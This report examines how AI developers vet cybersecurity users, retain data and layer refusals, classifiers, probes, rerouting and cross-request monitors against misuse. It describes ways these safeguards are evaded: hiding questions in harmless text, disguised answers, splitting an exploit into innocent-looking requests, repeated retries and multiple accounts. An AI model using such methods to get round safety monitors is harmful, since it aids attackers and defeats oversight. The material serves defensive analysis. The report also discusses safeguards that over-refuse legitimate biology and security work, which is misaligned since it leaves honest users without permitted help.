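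Vetting can help defenders as well as keep attackers out. In 2025, researchers proposed differential access, in which developers give defenders an advantage by shaping who receives a model's cyber capabilities. They complained that developers usually decide on access by asking how criminals could abuse a capability, and seldom ask whether important defenders could use it safely. If developers withhold a capability and attackers then get a similar one from an open model, the restriction has not helped defenders.

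The proposal has three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous. Under "promote access", the developer offers modest capabilities openly and may pay or help important defenders to adopt them. Under "manage access", it verifies identities, controls who can use each function, and favours organisations whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. Under "deny by default", it admits only a few users after rigorous vetting and monitors them continuously. A developer can combine these approaches, for instance by offering a bug-finding tool to everyone and an exploit-writing tool to a few laboratories.

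The developer chooses among applicants by asking whether an organisation could use the capability securely and how much of society depends on that organisation. A large telecommunications company may do well on both counts. A rural hospital matters a great deal to its patients but may have one overworked technician, so access to an exploit-writing model might do it more harm than good. The developer could instead give the hospital more limited access, such as a derived tool with reduced capabilities. Alternatively, the model's operator could stage simulated attacks on the hospital's behalf, so that the hospital never holds a credential that a thief could use.

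Tiered access requires the developer to identify and authenticate users reliably, control which capabilities each user can reach, and monitor what users do. Monitoring is the difficult part when the developer cannot observe the deployment. "Deny by default", the approach for the most dangerous capabilities, requires continuous monitoring as well as vetting, so a customer cannot use it to argue that passing a strict check should exempt them from monitoring. Tiered access also rests on arguments about how attackers and defenders behave, which real programmes have only begun to test.

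### Which tiers allow use without records

In April 2026, OpenAI was extending Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. The higher tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests, though OpenAI began with a limited group, partly because of concerns about visibility. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports OpenAI's warning that some capabilities might carry extra restrictions in "no-visibility" uses, such as zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic was more selective, giving chosen partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work through its Project Glasswing.

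The table compares these programmes with their successors, as OpenAI and Anthropic describe them on their support pages.

| Programme or model | Who can enter | What it unlocks | Is ZDR allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber, April 2026 | Individuals and teams after identity and trust checks | Fewer refusals; GPT-5.4-Cyber in the higher tiers | Possibly, with extra restrictions |
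| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments, after review | Fewer refusals on many general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Only with a separate approval |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses; individuals only as an exception | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber | Only with a separate approval |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval and a verified security setup | OpenAI's newest specialist model for cybersecurity | Apparently only with automated analysis of customer-held records |
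| Project Glasswing | Partners selected by Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work | Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of records for Mythos-class models |
| Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 | Approved partners | The same underlying model as Fable, without Fable's extra safeguards | No option listed; 30 days of records |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | General customers | The shared model with extra safeguards, chiefly in cybersecurity and biology | 30 days of records by default; ZDR for organisations that receive a notice |

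OpenAI approves customers for Daybreak and for zero data retention (ZDR) separately, so a vetted customer may have both but does not get ZDR automatically. The rules seem stricter for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. If a ZDR customer's request to this model fails, OpenAI advises the customer to check that it has set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for automated analysis across related requests. This advice implies that ordinary ZDR is not enough for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI requires ZDR customers who use the system to provide storage that they control. Their contracts may still say "zero data retention" even though records exist and OpenAI's software can analyse them.

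It is unclear whether Red organisations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber with ordinary ZDR. All of them are eligible for the model, and Daybreak's published rules do not exclude ordinary ZDR, but OpenAI may refuse it to a particular customer. OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into an attack. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model OpenAI built it from, completed 1.5 per cent with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access.

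OpenAI chose the requests itself, and a response is not necessarily a working attack, but the gap is still too large to dismiss. In Red, the model refuses almost none of these requests, which leaves vetting and whatever monitoring OpenAI can still do. A customer who wants GPT-5.6 Cyber under ordinary ZDR is therefore asking OpenAI to rely very heavily on vetting. Whoever judges that request should find out what would replace cross-request monitoring.

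The same test shows that Blue changes little for advanced work. Blue removes the outer filters that screen security requests, but the general model still refuses most of these tasks by itself. Blue is more useful for everyday defence. When OpenAI offered trusted access to the earlier GPT-5.5, vetted defenders had fewer requests refused when finding flaws and analysing malware, but OpenAI still blocked credential theft, stealth and attacks on other people's systems.

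OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less, whereas Anthropic's Mythos is Fable without the extra safeguards. A user who defeats those safeguards therefore reaches the model that Anthropic reserves for its partners. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a user who gets past the outer filters still faces a model that refuses most advanced attack requests. Anthropic therefore relies more on its filters, which matters most for organisations that are allowed to use Fable with zero data retention, because repeated attempts to get past the filters leave no record.

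Anthropic and OpenAI both require records of how their most permissive cyber models are used, even when the customer has been vetted. Customers can limit those records to some of their work. Anthropic lets them turn on retention for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others, and OpenAI has similar settings for each project. The bank could test its login pages in a workspace that keeps records and draft confidential loan agreements in another with ZDR. Security work can't always be kept apart from confidential data this way, because an engineer investigating a break-in may have to show the model the customer files that the intruder opened.

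Daybreak's rules cover only cybersecurity, so a laboratory cannot infer from them whether it may use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's biology model, under ZDR. The laboratory should expect different questions, because a reviewer would want to know about its biosafety practices and control over samples as well as its computers.

### What can go wrong after approval

OpenAI admits on its current application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these checks will probably not prevent all misuse. An entry check assesses a customer only at the time of application. In an invented example, a developer approves 2,000 organisations. The applicants included 20 impostors, and the check caught 18, so two got in. If one approved organisation in a hundred then has a credential stolen each year, 20 thieves also gain access within twelve months. Even a perfect entry check would have kept out only two of these 22 intruders.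 The example shows why a developer can spend too much effort on the application form and too little on what happens after approval.

In the bank's case, the danger is that a thief copies its API key a month after the bank passes every check. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list, so a thief using the key from home would be blocked. This control doesn't require access to prompts, so it is valuable under ZDR. It would not stop a thief who had taken over one of the bank's servers and sent requests from there. Hardware security keys have a similar gap. They protect a person's login, but a program typically calls the API with a stored string that anyone who reads it can reuse. Short-lived API keys would help because a copied key soon stops working.

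An employee who turns against the bank is harder to stop because his identity, hardware key and network address are all genuine. Under the contract, the bank could face large bills, but the employee would not pay them. He fears dismissal or prosecution, and both depend on somebody noticing what he did. If the developer deletes the text, only the bank's own logs can show that he asked about a rival's network when he should have been testing the bank's. Requiring a second person to approve the most dangerous tasks would at least force him to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

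Resale can hide the user from the developer. Daybreak's ordinary terms forbid customers to resell access or build it into products for outsiders. In June 2026, though, OpenAI launched a partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the programme lets vetted security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products and services for their clients. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, partners may obtain Blue or Red access, depending partly on their needs. OpenAI vets the vendors but may know little about their clients.

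The risk of misuse by a vendor's clients depends largely on who writes the prompts. If the vendor's staff run the model and give the client a list of flaws to fix, the client never controls the model, and the vendor can confirm that the client owns the systems under test. If the vendor's product passes the client's own prompts to the model, an unvetted user can reach the model through a vetted account. The developer could require the vendor to check each client and attach a stable code to that client's requests. The code need not reveal the client's name, but it would let the developer count each client's requests and block one client without disconnecting others, such as a hospital, that use the same product.

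OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test other people's systems only with explicit authorisation, but a developer that sees no prompts cannot tell which system a user is testing or whether its owner has agreed. A vendor can keep signed permissions and show them to the developer on request. Occasional audits of those files would check compliance without exposing users' conversations with the model, though a dishonest vendor might leave out the jobs it wanted to hide.

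### Who gets left out

Tiers tend to favour organisations that are easy to check. A large bank has audited accounts, a legal department and someone to manage access rights, while a skilled researcher who works alone may have none of these. Individuals can apply for Blue, but OpenAI gives them no way to apply for Red. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, so individuals cannot get reduced refusals on that model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from security researchers that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed.

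A lone researcher has less money to lose than a company and could not cover the damage from a serious attack. But independent researchers often depend heavily on their reputations, and a history of responsibly reporting flaws is better evidence of good intent than a company's registration number. The differential access proposal includes a scheme for giving many such researchers access to dangerous capabilities while managing and monitoring what they do, which seems a fair exchange. A researcher who accepts monitoring may be a safer user of Red than a large company that insists on ZDR, but a developer that admits only businesses never compares the two.

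Cost favours large customers too. OpenAI spent $1.2 million scanning the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for flaws and preparing patches, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. The $10 million in credits that OpenAI pledged when it introduced trusted access would pay for about eight projects of that size. OpenAI has since announced a $1 billion initiative for professionals in the programme who protect critical infrastructure, including electricity and water systems. This may help a water company with a security team, but it is less clear that it would help one whose only technician has no time to apply.

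The best answer to the charge of favouritism is that people can benefit from a model they cannot use. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, has begun releasing fixes. Everyone who installs them is safer, in poor countries as much as in rich ones, including people whom OpenAI would never admit to Red. The benefit does not extend to a hospital's own booking system, which outside researchers are unlikely to examine. Developers could help by having vetted partners test such systems free of charge.

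Applicants from poorer countries face a further disadvantage. A reviewer in California can look up a German company in a public register within minutes, but may have no reliable register for a company in a poorer country. Rejecting the applicant or leaving the application waiting is easiest, but a developer could accept references from a national cybersecurity agency or a local university. That would take more staff time and would sometimes let in a corrupt official's friends, so these approvals would need the same later checks as any other.

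### Private companies as licensing bodies

The complaints about fairness reflect a broader objection that a private company is deciding who may use a capability that can affect public safety. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend a member "in its sole discretion", and the programme's terms contain no right of appeal. A security company that loses access may lose its clients to a competitor that still has it. Applicants also have reason to doubt that a decision was impartial if the developer sells competing security products.

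Commercial pressure can make the rules too loose as well as too strict. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected its 30-day retention rule to be unpopular with customers and to pose real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic imposed the rule anyway, though it later relaxed it for some Fable customers. A developer feels the loss at once when a strict condition drives away a large customer, but other people may bear most of the harm if it drops the condition and misuse follows.

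Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would therefore give the task to public or independent bodies. They propose open access to limited models for learning, registered access to more capable models for research and development, and access to the most capable systems for vetted organisations. A body such as a national AI safety institute would certify each model's tier. They compare the international side of their proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. The comparison suits agreeing on criteria better than deciding individual applications, since the Task Force does not decide who may use the internet.

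The arguments for private licensing are mostly practical. Developers know their models and can disable an account within seconds, while Toh and Jain themselves describe thresholds set in law as slow and coarse. A country without a capable institute might also have nobody to process applications. These points justify leaving daily checks and emergency suspensions to the developer, but they do not explain why it should also write the criteria alone and make the final decision on rejected applicants. An outside body could take over both tasks without slowing down suspensions. Public licensing would still involve record-keeping, since Toh and Jain require identity checks and logging for every user of the most capable systems.

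## Safeguards that act on one request at a time

Providers use vetting to decide who may send requests to a model. They can then apply four safeguards to each request before deleting it, even under zero data retention (ZDR). The model can refuse, a classifier can block the prompt or the answer, a probe can check the model's internal activity for signs of a dangerous topic, and the provider can send a risky request to a weaker model. Anthropic uses all four in Fable 5.1.

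### Refusals trained into the model

A developer trains a model to refuse by collecting harmful requests, pairing them with suitable refusals, and adjusting the model's weights until it imitates these examples. People, or another model using written principles, then compare answers, and further training rewards the preferred kind. The refusal comes from the same model that would have answered, so it needs no extra computing and causes no delay.

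Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports how this layer performs with the outer safeguards switched off. Testers sent single harmful requests in seven languages. Through the API, with no system prompt (instructions the model receives before a conversation), the model gave no harmful help in 94.67 per cent of cases. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, the system prompt includes safety instructions and the figure was 99.53 per cent. The model refused none of the harmless requests through the API and 0.34 per cent on claude.ai. The bank calls the API and writes its own system prompt, so the lower score is probably the better guide to how the model would respond to a thief using the bank's key. Anthropic graded strictly, though, and many of the drug-related failures discouraged use but still included procedural detail.

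Those requests were undisguised. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran an automated test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Without external safeguards, the model refused only 14 per cent of them. Newer models may do better. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) adds that fine-tuning can undo refusal training, so a developer that lets unobserved customers fine-tune a model should not rely on that training. A model also cannot check a user's story, so a thief can easily claim to be the bank's tester. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

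### Classifiers on prompts and answers

A classifier is a separate model, usually smaller than the one it guards. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs using a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. For example, the rules permit explaining school chemistry but forbid helping to purify restricted chemicals. A model without trained refusals wrote example prompts and answers, some permitted and some forbidden. Software then translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some as jailbreaks. The classifiers learned from the results and a pool of harmless text.

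One classifier scores the prompt. Another scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Users can read the answer as it appears instead of waiting for a full check, but the provider cannot take back text they have already received. In the 2025 tests, a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the content, and one tester initially seemed to have bypassed the system.

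The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most dangerous questions in a field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. One later version, built to block chemical weapons information, refused over 95 per cent of the jailbreaks in the automated test. It added 0.38 percentage points to refusals in ordinary traffic and 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. Because the human attack results and these tolerable increases come from different systems, the study did not establish that any single system had both.

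*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in Anthropic's design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through harmless text so that the prompt classifier missed it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, which then looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the question. These attacks can also make the model less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally but 32.3 and 49 per cent under two of the attacks. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive worse help, although the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

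The team responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run, so they added a less demanding first stage, which is a probe in the final version, to screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones. In the table of results, a serious breach is a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

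| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious breaches found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

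The saving is large and believable. If the first system added roughly the 23.7 per cent that Sharma and colleagues measured, the last one would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of running the model, though the systems in the two studies guarded different models. The team measured the last system's refusal rate by running it silently beside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026. It flagged one query in 2,000.

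The gain in robustness is less certain. If the last system were as weak as the first, we would expect about 3.7 breaches in 198,000 attempts, with a roughly 12 per cent chance of seeing one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade in the third row, though this took much effort and automated tools. A developer can fairly claim that these classifiers make attacks slow and laborious, but not that they stop them.

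### Probes on the model's internal activity

A model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. A probe is a small formula that turns these activations into a warning score. The simplest probe computes σ(w · x + b), where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger a warning.

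The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no delay or cost. In one example, a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. The probe also tended to make different mistakes from the separate classifier, so combining them worked better than using either alone. If two checks each miss one attack in 100 and their failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both, but a second check that fails on the same prompts as the first adds nothing.

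Google DeepMind has put probes against cyber misuse into its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that very long prompts caused the most difficulty. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of attacks buried in long stretches of program code, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The version they chose uses the score of the most suspicious run of ten tokens, and missed 3 per cent. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to act as a classifier.

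| Type of prompt | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security, wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Plain short attack requests, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that turn malicious step by step, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests that another model had rewritten as stories, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

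The probe does about as well as the language model on plain attacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but worse on attacks that develop slowly or are disguised. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8 per cent of prompts for which the probe's result was least certain produced fewer errors overall than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do little against an attacker who adapts to them. A probe is cheap enough to check every token of every request from ZDR customers, but the figures in the last two rows are far too high for it to be the only safeguard.

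### Rerouting to a weaker model

A provider can send a blocked request to another model instead of returning an error. In Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and sends whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier, which weighs the exchange together with the probe's score. If the combined result is too high, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable on most interfaces. Rerouted requests take longer because the older model must process the prompt again, but honest users still get an answer.

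Rerouting limits the attacker to what the weaker model can do. Anthropic's classifiers fired consistently on all of the company's tests of hacking ability, and it concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds only for requests that the classifiers recognise, and an attacker has more reason to hide the purpose of a task than someone writing a benchmark does.

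The right substitute model for a blocked request depends on the request's subject. Fable 5 sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Opus 5 would be a doubtful choice for cybersecurity, because it came close to Mythos 5 on two tests of writing exploits when both had only two hours, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5*. A provider also has to review its substitute whenever it upgrades its older line of models.

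Users see a notice when Fable reroutes a cybersecurity or biology request, but an attacker also learns from the notice that the attempt failed. Another restriction in Fable 5 weakened answers to certain requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse (Fortune, 2026). Their objection is strong when the user is a scientist or an engineer, who might trust a bad answer and act on it. Under ZDR, the provider would have no stored text in which to find the mistake.

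### Honest users who get refused

Lowering a classifier's threshold flags more attacks but also more innocent users. Kramár and colleagues set theirs with explicit weights: 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. Wrongly flagging a defender thus counted one twenty-fifth as much as wrongly flagging an ordinary user. This makes sense for a mass product, but a low average refusal rate can then hide a high one among security teams.

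Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin for Fable 5 wider than in any earlier launch. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that much weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass had not exposed any special ability. Anthropic considered the problem minor but still trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

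Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because useful and dangerous research can look alike. It gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and cut the number of biology queries rerouted by about 85 per cent, which helped patients and clinicians most. Fable still reroutes queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic admits that professional biologists cannot yet use it for their research. The company does not say how many harmful requests the narrower classifier misses, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change reduced safety.

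Some cybersecurity users could also expect roughly 60 per cent fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The founder of a routing company told Axios that interventions were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude. According to thezvi, classifiers interrupted 42 per cent of Fable 5's work on one coding benchmark and 5 per cent of Opus 5's, while those on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never fired.

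Fable 5.1 now lets anyone search source code for flaws, but it still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is how companies ship software to customers. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. The rule is crude, but it works without knowing anything about the user, which makes it practical under zero data retention (ZDR). It also blocks independent researchers from examining products whose makers keep the source code secret.

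A refusal does the most harm during an emergency. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suffered a break-in in July 2026 and, as thezvi understood the reports, tried to respond with the ordinary commercial version of Claude. He blames the company for not obtaining an exemption for verified defenders. That is partly fair, but companies seldom know they will need one until an attack has begun. Hospitals and banks would benefit from applying for relaxed classifiers in advance, and a provider could remind them to do so when they sign up for zero data retention (ZDR).

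Deleting the text also makes wrong refusals harder to correct. To measure how often Fable 5.1 blocks defensive work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models. It could not have sampled traffic from a customer whose prompts it had deleted, and would have had to rely on complaints. Developers can train safeguards without customer data, since Sharma and colleagues took their harmless examples from contractors. But contractors may not think of the unusual requests that a hospital's network team makes.

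### Five hundred attempts

An attacker can get past even a very accurate classifier by trying repeatedly if nobody counts the failed attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The probability of at least one success in 500 attempts is then 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent.

If every failed attempt raises a flag and the provider closes the account at the fifth, the attacker gets five tries, and the chance of success falls to 1 − 0.999^5, about 0.5 per cent. The provider needs to store only the number of flags for each account, not prompts or outputs. Most ZDR promises should therefore allow this counter, though a customer may want the contract to mention it.

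An attacker can defeat the counter by opening more accounts. With five tries on each of 100 accounts, the chance is back to 39 per cent. The counter's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to get an account. It works far better in a vetted programme that checks identity than on a service that asks only for an email address.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, but real attempts are not independent. Someone who repeats a failed idea is less likely to succeed than the formula predicts, and someone who learns from each failure is more likely to. Anthropic's internal tests use an automated attacker that can learn from failure. It gets 400 calls, receives feedback when the safeguards block it, and can go back and try another approach. A human attacker could also practise on a cheap account of his own and use the bank's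 stolen key only once he had a method that worked, so the bank's counter would stay at zero. After the first success, the same method may get answers to many more questions without raising any flag, which is why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks.

False alarms limit how strict the counter can be. If one harmless request in 2,000 is flagged, a program that sends 10,000 harmless requests a month would collect five flags on average, and the provider would close more than half of such accounts within the month. A security tester would reach the fifth flag after about 75 harmless questions, at the 6.7 per cent rate that Kramár and colleagues measured for harmless security questions. If the provider closed the bank's whole account, a thief with one key could also lock out thousands of employees by sending five forbidden requests. The provider could instead suspend the single key,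 count flags as a share of requests, and ask the bank to explain before going further.

### When every part looks harmless

A counter doesn't help if the classifier never fires. A chat program normally sends the whole conversation so far with each new message, so a per-request classifier can often see how a discussion has developed. Even so, Kramár and colleagues' probe missed a quarter of the conversations that turned malicious gradually. An attacker can also start a new conversation at any time, so that the classifier sees only the latest piece.

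Outside testers partly got around Fable 5.1's safeguards by splitting a task into smaller requests. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, however, its testers broke a task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and Fable answered them. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

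Anthropic plays down the result because the attacks took much manual work and involved flaws that were already public. It also expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help. That may be true, but the system card reports no comparison run without Fable. Such a comparison matters because, if Fable's harmless-looking pieces did improve the weaker models' results, its classifiers did not prevent the uplift.

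More accurate classifiers would not solve this problem. Even a perfect classifier should allow each request the thief made with the bank's key. The provider can connect those requests only if it keeps some information about each one after answering it.

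## Detecting misuse spread over many requests

A monitor can link the thief's questions about a gateway, a server list and a database error only if it still has some record of the first when the third arrives. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research makes the general point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time. A short summary of each request, or even a running score for each account, may be enough in place of the full text, though every reduction loses evidence.

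Anthropic already keeps one reduced record of this kind. Even under ZDR, it retains the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. It can use those results to count repeated attempts to get past a classifier, but it cannot link the thief's requests, because the classifiers flag none of them.

### How suspicion builds up

A simplified case shows how much a monitor gains from remembering earlier requests. Suppose the monitor judges each stretch of activity, or window, as a whole, and an attacker is behind one window in 100,000. Suppose each of the thief's requests is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest engineer. By Bayes' rule, each such request triples the odds of an attack, provided the requests are independent of each other. One request raises the odds to 3 in 100,000, which is too low to act on, and a per-request classifier never gets further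 because it judges each request alone. Eleven requests in one window raise the odds to 3^11 / 100,000, or about 1.8 to 1, which is a probability of 64 per cent.

The monitor must first group requests that belong together, whether by API key, account, session, or a code that the customer attaches to each of its own users. Grouping by key is simplest, but hundreds of engineers may share the bank's key, and their ordinary requests can hide the thief's. Suppose each ordinary request is 0.9 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. If the monitor multiplies 100 of these factors into the same score, the odds drop from 1.8 to 1 to about 5 in 100,000. Separate keys for each program and codes for each user would therefore improve detection without revealing any more text.

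A month of traffic from a large company is too much for a language model to read at once, so the monitoring software next condenses each session into a few lines. The summary of the thief's first session should name the brand of gateway, not just say "question about network security", so that the software can connect it to a later request that might mention the same product. An attacker who suspects that software is summarising the session can add text to mislead it, such as a false claim that the work is part of an approved test.

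The software then scores the sequence, either by combining numbers as above or by giving the summaries to a language model and asking what the user seems to be trying to achieve. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor of the second kind in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks*. They broke harmful tasks into harmless-looking steps, which succeeded 87 per cent of the time on average against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They then added a small model that judged all the steps so far whenever a new one arrived. With carefully written instructions, it achieved a defence success rate of 93 per cent, and it remained effective when the attacker mixed in unrelated tasks. But their monitor received the steps of an attack together. If a thief starts a new session for every step, perhaps with a different key, a monitor will receive the steps together only if the software has grouped those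 sessions correctly.

If the score is high enough, the software escalates the case. It might ask a stronger model to review the sequence, then alert a person, who can question the customer, limit the account or close it.

Anthropic's Clio system can find patterns across conversations without staff having to read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). It uses a language model to summarise each conversation without private details, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts a description of each group. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. It also exposed a network of accounts that were producing text to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few users, so it is suited to detecting campaigns that use many accounts and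 would probably overlook a lone thief using a single key.

### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitor mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000,000 windows, of which 10 are malicious. If it detects 90 per cent of the malicious windows and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, it produces nine correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1 per cent of its flags are correct.

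A second automated review of the flagged windows greatly raises the share of flags that are real. If it confirms 95 per cent of the real cases and 1 per cent of the false ones, an average of 8.55 real flags and 10 false ones remain, so about 46 per cent are real. The two stages together catch slightly fewer of the malicious windows, 85.5 per cent instead of 90 per cent.

This improvement depends on the second review making different mistakes from the first. Two language models that read the same summaries will probably share some errors. For example, an engineer who tests the bank's defences all day may look like an attacker to both. If the second review confirmed 20 per cent of the false alarms instead of 1 per cent, 200 false alarms would remain, and only about 4 per cent of the remaining flags would be real. The second review would do better if it read the full text, which is one reason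 to keep the full text.

At these rates, if the bank is a typical customer and produces 10,000 windows a month, the first monitor alone sends it ten false alarms a month and one real alert about every eleven months. A security team that has found nothing in a hundred alerts will probably read the next one less carefully. Adding a second review whose mistakes are independent of the first monitor's reduces this to one alert about every five months, and nearly half of these are real. Automated review therefore has to remove most of the false alarms before a customer can usefully review the remaining alerts.

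### The 30-day rule

Anthropic's retention rule for covered models took effect on 9 June 2026, on every platform that offers them. It affected organisations that had ZDR and wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations the company already kept. Anthropic gave espionage by states and extortion with stolen data as examples of misuse it hoped to detect by keeping the data.

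Anthropic stores the text sent through its own API and searches it with automated systems. By default, no employee can read it. If the systems flag a conversation, a member of a small approved group may open it, and every access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot suppress or change. By reading the conversation, a reviewer can clear up many false alarms in minutes. Anthropic also keeps the records of all its direct customers in one place, so it can notice when the same attacker is behind two accounts.

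Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 describes an operation of the kind the company hopes to catch. According to Pogorelec, the attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations and used an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself), which delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each agent's share of the work might have looked small, but a monitor that retained data from earlier sessions could detect the same credentials being reused. The case is good evidence that such attacks happen, but it doesn't show that detecting them requires 30 days of records. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic has argued only for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" and has not claimed that the calculation requires 30 days.

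### Why Anthropic changed course

Customers objected on social media as soon as Anthropic announced the rule, according to Metz. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, at first made the two models available on Amazon Bedrock only to customers who switched on a setting called "provider_data_share", under which AWS retained their data and shared it with the model's developer. InfoQ (2026) describes a policy that companies could use to forbid the setting everywhere except in accounts with an approved purpose and a signed data agreement. By the time Anthropic suspended both models because of the US export controls, some teams had already agreed to share data in order to use them.

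AWS later changed its terms. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS now stores the retained text itself and does not pass it to the developer, but its staff may review Fable traffic that a classifier has flagged. A bank that already trusts Amazon with its files might accept this more readily, but it would not satisfy a law firm whose duty of secrecy covers every outsider.

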